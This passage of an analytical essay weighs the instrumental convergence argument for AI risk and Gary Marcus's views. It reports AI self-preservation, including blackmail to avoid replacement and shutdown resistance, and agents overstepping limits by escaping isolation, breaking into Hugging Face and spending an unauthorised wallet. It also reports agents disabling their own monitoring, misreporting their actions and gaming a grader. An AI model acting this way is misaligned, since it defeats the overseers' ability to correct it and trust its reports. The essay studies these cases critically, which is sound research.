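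Häggström allows that an AI might sometimes change its goal. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip maximiser changed its goal, and promise to make 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The maximiser would then give up its goal because that would produce more paperclips. Häggström uses this case to show that even a change of goal can result from instrumental reasoning, so the argument for AI risk needs only one kind of intelligence.

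Häggström thinks Müller and Cannon's argument could succeed only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, and notes that an objective morality might not favour human survival anyway. Since we cannot be certain that they hold, he thinks some risk remains. He put the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe within a century at around 10 per cent.

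Adding the convergence thesis would repair part of Müller and Cannon's version of the argument. In their version, an uncontrolled AI could have any goal, but the argument gives no reason to expect a harmful one. Convergence supplies a reason, because even an AI with a harmless goal might compete with us for resources. It also helps with their complaint about intelligence, because goal preservation, one of Omohundro's original drives, explains why an AI might reflect on its goal without revising it. But the repaired argument would still need the strong thesis to show that the competition would end in disaster.

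The repair also assumes that the AI has a definite final goal to protect. Häggström admits that his reasoning is slightly circular, because he assumes that stable final goals are possible. He suggests that people change their goals because they don't know their final goals, or may not have any. Language models, which have learned from human writing, may be more like people in this respect than like the paperclip maximiser. If so, Müller and Cannon's objection applies better to language models than to the paperclip maximiser.

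### An incentive to weaken human control

*The Veto Variable*, an August 2026 paper by Aaron Kingsley Clark of Eastern University, makes this assumption explicit. Clark considers an AI that treats its goal as settled and does not think people could teach it anything about what that goal should be or correct its mistakes in pursuing it. He also assumes that the AI maximises expected utility and that its goal does not depend on the welfare of the people who can overrule it. For such an AI, their power to overrule it can only be a disadvantage.

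Suppose, for example, that the AI expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if nobody intervenes. There is a 5 per cent chance that people will overrule it, and it would then achieve 60 units less, so its expected loss is 3 units. Reducing the chance to 1 per cent would cut the expected loss to 0.6 units, a gain of 2.4. The AI has an incentive to do this if any available method would use up less than 2.4 units, and no incentive if every method would use up more.

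The direction of this effect is the same for every goal that meets the conditions, so Clark doesn't need to know which goals are common. This avoids Gallow's objection that the results depend on the chosen distribution over goals. But the size of the effect depends on the goal and the circumstances, and Clark concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". The AI might get rid of its overseers, influence them, make itself indispensable or obey, depending on what it would have to give up for each option.

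The most original part of *The Veto Variable* concerns AIs with good goals. An AI that wanted to maximise human welfare would have no reason to kill everyone, but might still want to control the few people who could stop it. If it added up everyone's welfare equally, harm to a thousand overseers would count for very little among eight billion people. On Clark's assumptions, if capturing the overseers would let the AI achieve an extra 1 per cent of its goal, at least 1 per cent of the population, or 80 million people, would have to share the power to overrule it for the harm to them to outweigh the gain. The threshold also depends on how the most the AI could achieve compares with the population's total welfare, and Clark assumes without evidence that the two are equal.

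The result changes if the AI thinks its overseers might be right. Suppose half of their interventions would correct a mistake and gain the AI 80 units, while the other half would lose it 60. Each intervention would then gain the AI 10 units on average, so it would want people to keep the power to intervene, though it might still try to prevent the interventions it thought were wrong. Clark accepts that an AI uncertain about its goal may prefer to defer to people, which is close to what Russell hopes to build. Clark also says that nobody has tested whether AI systems doubt their own competence.

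### From the weak thesis to the strong one

To get from the weak thesis to the strong one, we need to add several claims about at least one AI system, or a group of them. Carlsmith's 2024 essay supplies most of the list:

- **It makes plans, carries them out and considers taking power.** A person who goes to fetch coffee never thinks of taking over the world to make sure of getting it. An AI able to run a company would probably have the planning ability, though it might not look that far beyond its job.
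- **It cares about the distant enough future.** In Grace's example, someone who mainly wants to win a timed game of chess should not spend the time earning money for better training. Companies want AIs that can work towards next year's profits, but Carlsmith thinks it is a weak point of the classic arguments that they often assume an AI will care about the whole future of the universe.
- **It prefers the world it could actually take to the best it could do without taking it.** You might accept a flourishing kingdom as a gift but not want one that you had to destroy with nuclear weapons first. AIs that needed one another's help would also have to share what they won.
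- **Its objections to lying, stealing or killing don't stop it.** With many routes to power, it might find one that its scruples didn't quite cover. With only a few, fairly crude training against deception and violence might be enough to block them all.
- **Its chance of success is high enough, given what failure would cost.** An AI that wanted only one paperclip would be foolish to conquer the world to protect it if the attempt carried a 1 per cent chance that someone would destroy the paperclip.
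- **It succeeds, and the result is a permanent catastrophe.** Thorstad cites work by Adam Bales, who distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment" and argues that many such outcomes would fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

If each of the six claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be 26 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be 1.6 per cent. However, more capable AIs would raise several of these chances together. Carlsmith and Tarsney both find convergence most informative about AIs that could take over easily.

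Carlsmith thinks we should also study the incentives of less capable AIs closely, because they will come first, and people may be able to use them for alignment research and computer security before anyone builds an AI that could take over easily.

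## What experiments and incidents with current AI show

Experiments in which AI systems seek power or resist shutdown show only what today's AI does, in situations where people can tolerate a failure. To predict what a far more capable AI would do with a real chance to take over, we also need to know why today's AI behaves as it does. If models resist shutdown because they imitate stories about evil computers, better training text might stop the behaviour. If they resist because shutdown would keep them from finishing their work, the behaviour could become more common as they get better at recognising what helps them finish it.

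Observed behaviour therefore can't completely replace the theoretical argument, but it can support or weaken it. An experiment is evidence of convergent instrumental goals to the extent that:

- the system interferes with shutdown or oversight, or takes resources, because doing so serves its task;
- the same behaviour appears across tasks with different goals;
- the behaviour weakens when it would no longer serve the task.

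A model could meet all three conditions without having a lasting goal of its own. Like Russell's coffee robot, it might aim only to finish its current task. Its behaviour would still be instrumental, but people could change its goal by changing its instructions.

### Threatened replacement

The best-known experiment began with a safety test of Claude Opus 4, an AI model from Anthropic. In a fictional scenario, the model learned that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), the testers left it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, and it usually chose blackmail. Anthropic said the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself when it had any.

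In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues then ran similar tests on models from several companies and found the same problem in models other than Claude. In one condition, they gave the models no explicit goal and removed every conflict with the company except the threat of replacement. Most models still attempted blackmail, even though they had been told that the new system would have the same goals.

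This is alarming, but it doesn't fit the instrumental explanation well. As with Bostrom's self-copying software, an agent that cares only about its ends has little reason to survive if a successor will pursue them at least as effectively. Some models did give instrumental reasons. They argued that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well, or they doubted that the new system had the same goals. Others simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the cause was a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

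Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic now believes the model was imitating internet text that portrays AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation". Imitation would explain why a model might protect itself even when this served no goal. The scenario also resembles a thriller, with a secret affair, a threatened machine and a five o'clock deadline, so a model trained to continue text might well continue it as one.

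Earlier Claude models had blackmailed people in up to 96 per cent of test runs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which followed a year of work on the problem, reports that it helped to train Claude on documents about the principles Anthropic wants it to follow and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes Anthropic as saying that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 never blackmail anyone in testing. But Silicon Canals, in a correction to its own earlier article, noted that Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had a rate just above zero and that later models may have read about the test during training.

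Even if stories about admirable AIs eliminated blackmail entirely, that would not show what had caused it, just as aspirin relieves headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin. The stories might work just as well if the blackmail came from instrumental reasoning, by giving the model an objection to blackmail that outweighs the reasons for it.

Imitation is a more persuasive explanation for why models acted to protect other AI models in a University of California study. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers thought the models might have learned from human writing to protect loved ones and strangers, or might have a "general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". An AI could have an instrumental reason to protect another model that was helping with its work, but the convergence thesis does not predict that it would do so without such a reason.

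### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether thirteen leading models would resist being shut down during a task. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) calls this the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. The models worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

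The models' resistance to shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. When the user told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the user added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the user said that shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

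A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models had misunderstood what people wanted. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same test and found that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it treated as its main goal. The maths was very easy, and the model's reasoning often raised the possibility that dealing with the shutdown notice was the real puzzle. When the team made clear that shutdown took precedence, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting.

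This counts strongly against a survival instinct, and so does another result that Thorstad reports. Resistance also vanished when the team told the models they were being shut down because people were going to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted harder.

The reanalysis is much weaker evidence against instrumental reasoning, and in one respect it supports it. When the team asked the models to shut down only after finishing the problems, they complied perfectly. This is what the third condition requires, because shutdown no longer stopped them from completing the task. Confused instructions and instrumental reasoning are therefore compatible explanations of the earlier resistance. The task gave the models a reason to continue, and the ambiguous instructions left open whether they were allowed to.

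Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Some argue that if a sentence in plain English reliably overrides the task, developers could tell every model that obeying its users always comes first. Others reply that nobody can foresee every unwanted act that might help with a task, so a model that accepts shutdown because it was told to might still do something else its users would forbid. A general instruction to follow the user's intentions may not be enough either, because the model in this test often misjudged them.

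### When the approved route is blocked

The benchmark *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) tests the three conditions more directly. It gave ten models seven tasks of the kind that a remote office worker might do. Each task had an approved route and a shortcut. In one, a team was about to run out of money for its cloud services, and the model could either cut costs and ask for an extension or take another team's credits without the necessary approval. In others, the shortcut interfered with controls that would end the model's session or its work.

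Each model did every version of every task three times, giving 210 runs per version and 1,680 in total. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The table shows how many of those 86 runs came from each of the eight versions. Some counts are calculated from the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
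| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| As baseline, but someone is watching | 6 |
| As baseline, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| As baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical and the stakes are existential | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

The fall from 17 to 1 when the shortcut became useless is consistent with instrumental reasoning, but the rules permitted the shortcut in both versions, and taking a permitted step because it helps is simply competent work. The rise from 4 to 37 is more worrying because the rules forbade the shortcut both times, and the models took it far more often when they could not finish without it. They still refrained in 173 of the 210 runs where they needed it. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 transferred the credits and wrote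 that the finance department would sort it out afterwards, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Dramatic language in the prompt had almost no effect. If the models had been acting out stories about desperate machines, we might expect them to respond when the prompt called success critical or raised existential stakes, but they responded much more to what would work. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most cases either. A review of the 86 runs found that the shortcut clearly served the task in 83. In 74 of those, the model had tried the approved route first, and in 69 it had opened the rules or another document that marked the boundary.

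The benchmark meets the second condition only in part. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases, and two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which are also very capable, never took the shortcut, so seeing that a forbidden step is useful can't be enough to make a model take it. In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved route was blocked, and a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4.

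Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues saw no sign of strategic planning against users, although some models inaccurately described what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved".

### Habits rewarded in training

If training often rewards a model for getting past obstacles, the model may learn to do so by habit, without working out each time that it is useful. In much of today's training, developers use automatic checks to reward a model, for instance when it answers a maths problem correctly or writes a program that passes a test. If this kind of training causes instrumental behaviour, the behaviour should increase as training goes on.

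In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for such an increase in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released versions from different stages of training. They tested 16 of these versions on InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written tasks about avoiding shutdown, copying oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour and similar topics. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed instrumental reasoning.

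The share of responses that did was 25.0 per cent after the model had learned from example answers, and 38.2 per cent after it had also learned which of two answers people prefer. It reached 46.1 per cent early in the training with automatic checks, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. The share for a larger version of the model also declined, from 35.5 per cent after the first stage to 22.4 per cent at the end.

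The overall fall is probably real. Between the first copy and the last, 13 responses stopped being instrumental and 3 became instrumental. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2 per cent of the time. The peak is less certain, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the responses at that stage, close to the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

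So training on automatic checks doesn't steadily make a model more inclined to pursue instrumental goals. But this model could only write about what it would do. Its training also rewarded right answers, so we can learn little from it about agents that can use tools and sometimes earn rewards by cheating.

### Incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides evidence of that kind. It describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had told the model to report some results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results publicly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got around the restrictions that blocked it. Earlier models had given up at the same point. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes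 that OpenAI had trained the model not to give up, and that the model also applied this to the limits on its own access.

Three of the possible explanations apply to this case: the instructions conflicted, training had rewarded persistence, and getting past the restrictions helped with the task as the model interpreted it.

A far more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents it had meant to isolate instead communicated with one another, gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies attempts to cheat on the test as a primary cause.

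The agents struggled most with tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one the models had solved. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had found a smaller effect of the same kind when they blocked the approved route.

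By then, most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating. They kept breaking in because they had read that the grader would also check how they got those answers. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the further break-ins gained them nothing. This suggests that the agents were reasoning about what would serve their goal rather than acting from habit, because a habit would not depend on what they had read about the grader.

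The goal itself, passing the test by any available means, may well have come from training. OpenAI found that a related kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced it. Bengio gave the same explanation in a September essay, writing that when the scoring program misses the cheating, it rewards the model anyway, which makes the cheating more likely.

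Some agents went further and stopped considering what would help with their own tasks. They sought access, information, credentials and "other broadly useful capabilities" for the group. Of the behaviour described here, this comes closest to the drives Omohundro predicted, because agents with different tasks pursued the same general means. But the tasks were all of one type, and the agents picked up goals from one another, so they did not all arrive at these means independently. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users have.

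OpenAI began publishing reports on other cases that September under a new disclosure framework, as Forlini reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). By mid-October it had disclosed 19 incidents, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One of them is a simple case of an AI taking a resource because it would help with a task. A model paid for something it needed from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. The model considered whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned".

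Two cases from early October fit the thesis less well. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission. One had been told earlier not to send messages, and applied this to security alerts. The other was trying to make a program match a reference version that had no monitoring. Neither seems to have needed less monitoring to do its job, so these look more like overly literal readings of instructions than attempts to escape control. But a literal reading doesn't explain why the second agent then falsely told its user that it had left the monitoring in place. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet.

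Incidents have an advantage over experiments because nobody designed them to produce a striking result. But we usually can't rerun them without the instrumental reason to see whether the behaviour goes away. We also don't know how many uneventful runs there were for each bad one. The true number of incidents may also be higher than the number reported. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, relies mostly on public reporting and can't rule out much more severe cases. According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to investigate the "motives" behind the worst incidents and how training produced them. Such investigations could help show which of the explanations is right.

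### From shutdown tests to catastrophe

Thorstad's paper, which appeared in June 2026, asks how much this kind of evidence can support the case for existential risk. He considers what he calls the Empirical Argument:

1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Therefore, unless developers do a lot to prevent it, some leading future systems will probably do so too.
3. Therefore, some future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

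He doesn't expect critics to dispute the first two steps. He has four objections to the third, mainly concerning the experiment with maths problems. First, the models in that experiment were not doing anything harmful. Second, it was a single study of a single task. Third, most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model, Grok 4, and the results for the other twelve could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. Fourth, the Google DeepMind team removed the resistance in the models it tested by explaining the request better.

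The point about harm is the strongest. A student who ignores the bell to finish an exam question will still leave if the building is on fire. Thorstad thinks an AI would similarly treat an urgent request to shut down as a sign that carrying on could have terrible results, which would give it a new reason to comply if it cared about those results. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when he asks. The dog doesn't always do what he wants, but that doesn't make it a danger to him.

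This argument requires the AI to care at least somewhat about the harm or about what people want. Thorstad says that anyone who expects catastrophe has to defend the assumption that the AI won't care. That is fair, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face show that knowing about an objection does not always stop an AI. One noted that an attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but still gave weight to the goal of finding a solution. Another had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems, but set those doubts aside when a fellow agent told it to go ahead.

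The incident happened after Thorstad's paper and weakens his first two objections, since agents working on many tasks did real damage to another company. It gives less support to the third step of the argument, because the agents were not refusing a clear request to stop and OpenAI was able to shut the activity down. The top tier of METR's severity scale is for agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down, which would be much closer to what the third step describes.

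Defenders of the convergence thesis reply that it predicts early signs like these, for the reason Soares gave about long tasks and obstacles. On this view, it isn't surprising that explicit instructions still stop today's models, because those models are only beginning to reason about what would help them. A model with no lasting goals wouldn't be much safer, because it could rediscover in each new task that it would do better with more access and less interference.

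The evidence favours this view over LeCun's 2019 claim that AI will do nothing of the kind unless someone designs it to. But people who expect future AI to cut corners occasionally and people who expect it to take over would both have predicted a forbidden shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, so the result does little to decide between them. It supports the claim that some agents pursue convergent means to some degree, which is stronger than the weak thesis but much weaker than the strong one.

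The reply must also be falsifiable. If resistance confirms the thesis, and its absence shows only that the models are not yet capable enough, no experiment could count against it. A fairer prediction is that, without training to prevent it, interference will become more common as agents become more capable and their tasks get longer, but only where interference helps. GPT-5.5's clean record on short office tasks, followed within months by the Hugging Face incident on very hard ones, fits that prediction. But nobody has yet run the same controlled tasks at increasing lengths on a series of increasingly capable models.

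The answer affects how much developers should give up for safety. Thorstad discusses a proposal to train agents that don't care how long they keep running, so that they have no reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose such an agent can collect one coin in a short game or, by extending the game, 100 coins in a long one. It chooses between the two lengths at random, so it collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. That loss may be justified if agents are going to resist shutdown in the situations that matter most, but it brings very little benefit if clear instructions are enough to make capable agents accept shutdown.

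## Marcus's own case for AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Since the spring of 2023, Marcus has argued that companies are giving unreliable AI systems access to almost everything, and that criminals, governments and reckless executives could do great harm with them. These risks don't require an AI to have goals of its own, so his case doesn't depend on why an agent might resist shutdown.

### Mediocre AI with too much access

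In March 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said publicly that he worried about people losing control of self-improving machines. When Marcus shared the warning on Twitter, some readers thought he had changed his mind about AI. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, an essay from the same month, he said he had not. He still thought language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and he didn't see rapid self-improvement as an immediate possibility. His near-term worry was "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed.

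Marcus argued that people can do enormous damage without being geniuses. "The critical variable is not intelligence but power", he wrote, and power often means access. Someone of modest intelligence who had the nuclear codes could destroy the world. A language model that makes things up does little harm in a laboratory, but it could do much more once it can operate other software and contact people. When he wrote this, the company Adept had just raised $350 million to connect language models to nearly every software tool.

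He then described how this could kill many people, though humanity might not literally be "wiped from the earth". Europol, the European Union's police agency, had warned that language models would help criminals imitate particular people and write convincing phishing messages in greater numbers, and would help terrorists gather information. Marcus thought AI-assisted terrorism, perhaps combined with mass propaganda, could lead to nuclear war or to the deliberate spread of a pathogen worse than Covid-19. He said nobody had any idea how likely this was.

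Mediocre AI could be enough because criminals succeed through numbers as well as skill. Suppose people attempt 1,000 attacks a year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off a war. The chance that at least one does so is about 1 per cent. If AI lets people make 10,000 attempts, the chance rises to about 9.5 per cent, even if no attack is cleverer. The real increase would probably be smaller, because this assumes that banks, police forces and armies don't become more suspicious after earlier attacks.

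One of Marcus's examples was that GPT-4 got a worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Mitchell later reported that a human had suggested using the worker, which weakens the story as evidence of AI scheming. But this hardly affects Marcus's argument, because he was worried about what such a model could do "in the hands of a bad actor".

That June he told the news agency AFP, in an interview carried by Taipei Times (2023), that he was not very concerned about extinction "because the scenarios are not that concrete". He had signed the March open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but not the one-line statement in May that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. He thought it fair to ask why signatories such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were building AI if they believed in that risk. As an example of a serious danger, he suggested that someone might use AI to cause chaos in financial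 markets, Americans might wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute might escalate to nuclear war.

A concrete scenario is easier to prepare for, but it isn't necessarily likely. Marcus's example requires the attack on the markets, serious damage, blame for Russia, and escalation to nuclear war. If each of these four steps had a one in five chance, given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a 0.16 per cent chance. Many other sequences are possible, so the total risk from misuse could be much higher. Similarly, a person might have good reason to expect an AI to seek power without being able to say how it would take over.

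The Star ran another version of the interview under the headline *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, which makes his view sound more settled than it was, since he had said he was not that concerned "at least for now". A month earlier, in the podcast episode *Will Humanity Survive AI?* (Mounk, 2023), he had argued that the industry was on the wrong path to superintelligence but that AI superior to people might eventually threaten humanity. His position was mainly about timing, as in his 2013 New Yorker essay.

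### The debate with Liron Shapira

In May 2025 Marcus debated Liron Shapira, whose podcast Doom Debates aims to make the public aware of "imminent extinction from AGI". They debated whether p(doom) is about 50 per cent or less than 1 per cent, and Marcus defended the lower figure (*Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira, 2025).

He summarised his side two months later in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. He considered catastrophe likely but extinction "vanishingly unlikely". He argued that AI might kill some humans but was unlikely to kill them all, because they are genetically diverse, live all over the world and are very resourceful. He also doubted that AI would become malicious in the near future.

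Marcus's summary doesn't mention instrumental goals. The episode has chapters on humanity's "immune system", self-improvement and the meaning of AI agency, but no chapter title mentions instrumental goals. Shapira knew the argument, though. In an interview for the Nonzero Newsletter, Shapira used the paperclip example to explain instrumental convergence and then described a business assistant that seeks power.

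The point about malice doesn't answer that argument. Yudkowsky had told Marcus at the 2023 roundtable that an AI could kill people because it was indifferent to them. In his essay, Marcus calls the paperclip example "contrived", which is fair, since few machines would care only about paperclips. But the example can still illustrate a real incentive, and Marcus doesn't explain why an AI with a more ordinary goal would have no use for power.

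Human diversity is a better argument that humanity would survive, at least in a pandemic. If a disease killed 99.9 per cent of eight billion people, eight million would survive and could perhaps rebuild. But after a successful AI takeover, the survivors would still have to deal with the AI.

### Elon Musk and the rise to 3 per cent

By July 2025 Marcus had raised his p(doom) to "maybe 3%" because of Elon Musk. On 9 July Musk presented Grok 4, a language model from his company xAI. He said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". He also hoped to build tens of billions of robots.

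The release went badly. Grok produced antisemitic remarks and other abuse for days, and it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering, including on a question about pizza. xAI attributed one episode, in which Grok expressed admiration for Hitler, to three small changes. Marcus concluded that the company was aligning its models by trial and error. He also agreed with an Anthropic employee who criticised xAI for departing from other developers' safety practices.

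Marcus listed eleven things that might be needed to "really screw up the planet". Most of them describe a person with worldwide reach, influence over information and governments, devoted followers, impulsiveness, and malice or "at least a kind of reckless indifference". He thought Musk fitted this description. Only two are about AI, which would have a great deal of power without necessarily being very smart, and would not be fully under control.

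The list resembles Yudkowsky's argument, except that the danger comes from a man rather than a machine. Marcus accepts that a powerful person could cause a disaster through indifference alone, but in his debate with Shapira he had treated AI's lack of malice as reassuring. If indifference is enough to make a powerful person dangerous, it should be enough to make a powerful machine dangerous too, although Marcus can still doubt that machines will have comparable power or act on goals of their own.

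Bayes' theorem gives a rough idea of how strong the evidence from one bad week had to be to justify Marcus's new estimate. If he started at 0.5 per cent, the week's events had to be about six times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that was not. If "vanishingly unlikely" meant 0.1 per cent, they had to be about 30 times as likely. This is a lot to infer from a chatbot's failures and Musk's remarks, especially since his wealth and political influence were already well known.

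The new figure makes more sense as a correction to Marcus's earlier assumption that people could eventually stop anyone who misused AI, such as someone making biological weapons at home. Musk made him consider someone nobody could easily stop. The standard argument for AI risk changes in the same way when it moves from an AI that causes accidents to one that can defeat attempts to correct it.

Grok's offensive answers were evidence of misalignment, because xAI presumably didn't want its product to praise Hitler. But the answers gained Grok nothing, so they weren't evidence of convergent goals. Marcus's increase therefore doesn't show that he moved towards the thesis. He also thought Grok was "hardly smart enough to map out an effective world domination". The economist Noah Smith made a similar change in 2026, according to Shapira, who interviewed him. Smith's p(doom) had risen sharply, but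 he still doubted that a superintelligence would have a reason to kill us.

### The quarrel with the doomers

In the first half of 2026 Marcus wrote *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, which accuses people who fear AI of speeding it up. He argues that their repeated claims that AGI was near gave the AI companies free publicity and convinced governments that language models were vital to national survival. His main example is a dispute between Pete Hegseth, who runs the US Defense Department, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei refused to let the department use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without a human in the loop, and Hegseth turned to OpenAI. Marcus fears that unreliable AI in war could cause thousands or millions of deaths.

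Marcus says only that the hype was "perhaps in part" why Hegseth was so aggressive. This caution is sensible, because the companies promoted their own products and governments could see for themselves that the products were useful. Even if warnings of extinction did enrich the companies, that would be a reason to word the warnings differently, but it wouldn't be evidence about whether AI will seek power.

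Marcus also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the doomers' predictions have nearly all been wrong. Mock says they warned for years about AI systems doing things their creators didn't intend, but forgot to ask what the US government would do with the technology. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks only about what the machines will do and not about how people will use them. But that July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI intending it, which is an example of the behavior the doomers had warned about.

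The essay includes a passage Marcus drafted in the summer of 2025, when he was "hard-pressed" to find any field where language models acted without human intervention. He wrote that discussion of AGI risk becomes relevant only if AI can outcompete human scientists and technologists, and that he saw no sign of this outside menial work. AI has since solved research problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, and agents work alone for long periods. By Marcus's own test, the discussion is now relevant, though he could still say that the systems are too unreliable to trust.

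Marcus was more tolerant in 2023, when he wrote that criticising people for focusing on the "wrong risks" was not helping anybody. Sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, he said, but that is no reason to stop working on sepsis. In 2026 he complained that "unrealistic melodrama sucks away attention" from cybercrime, misinformation and pornographic deepfakes. He could reply that he now objects to false predictions rather than to the choice of subject. That would be fair for claims that AGI is two years away, but not for the claim that a capable AI would have reasons to seek power, which doesn't depend on a date.

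His recent statements follow the same pattern. On 9 September 2026, in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, Marcus passed on the concerns of Tao, a leading mathematician, and of someone who had just left Anthropic. A day later he published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, had told Cooper, a television journalist, that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus told readers not to worry about that scenario, but he defended Coxon against false attacks on his career and said that some of his claims were true.

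At the end of that month, as concern grew about AI models escaping control, he appeared in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). In *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, Moriarty (2026) reports a similar warning from early October that AI will cost human lives and that the White House's safety frameworks are inadequate. On 24 October, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), Marcus listed the harms he already saw, including phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacking that some called "Black October". He admitted that the effects on employment had been more modest than some had expected.

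### Catastrophe or extinction

Marcus says he usually argues for a risk of catastrophe rather than extinction, and the difference matters when deciding what to work on. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of an AI-related disaster that kills 1 per cent of the world's population. The expected loss is 24 million lives, compared with 240 million for a 3 per cent chance of extinction. Extinction would then be the bigger concern even for someone who counted only people alive today. The expected losses are equal when the chance of extinction is 0.3 per cent. Marcus has raised his estimate of that chance from "vanishingly unlikely" to 3 per cent, which may have been enough for his own estimates to give extinction priority.

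An existential risk need not involve extinction, and the harm to democracy that Marcus worries about could lead to another kind. He told Taipei Times that people who won elections through disinformation might then change the rules. If they used AI to keep power permanently, humanity could lose its long-term potential even if few people died. Skeptic's *Taming Silicon Valley*, which introduces his 2024 book of the same name, mentions both "the downfall of democracy" and "even our extinction" as possible outcomes.

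But such a regime would be hard to make permanent with mediocre AI. Dictators have always depended on officials and soldiers who might stop obeying them. To replace them, a regime would need AI that could do their work reliably for many years. Marcus can explain how unreliable AI might start a war or help to end a democracy, but he would have to assume more capable AI to explain why people could never recover.

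### What poor control adds

Marcus wrote in 2023 that "the real issue is control", and poor control is one of his eleven conditions. People can lose control of an AI that makes mistakes, but they will normally switch it off once they notice the damage. If an AI running a city's water supply were causing 1,000 deaths a day, stopping it after three days instead of 300 would limit the deaths to 3,000 instead of 300,000.

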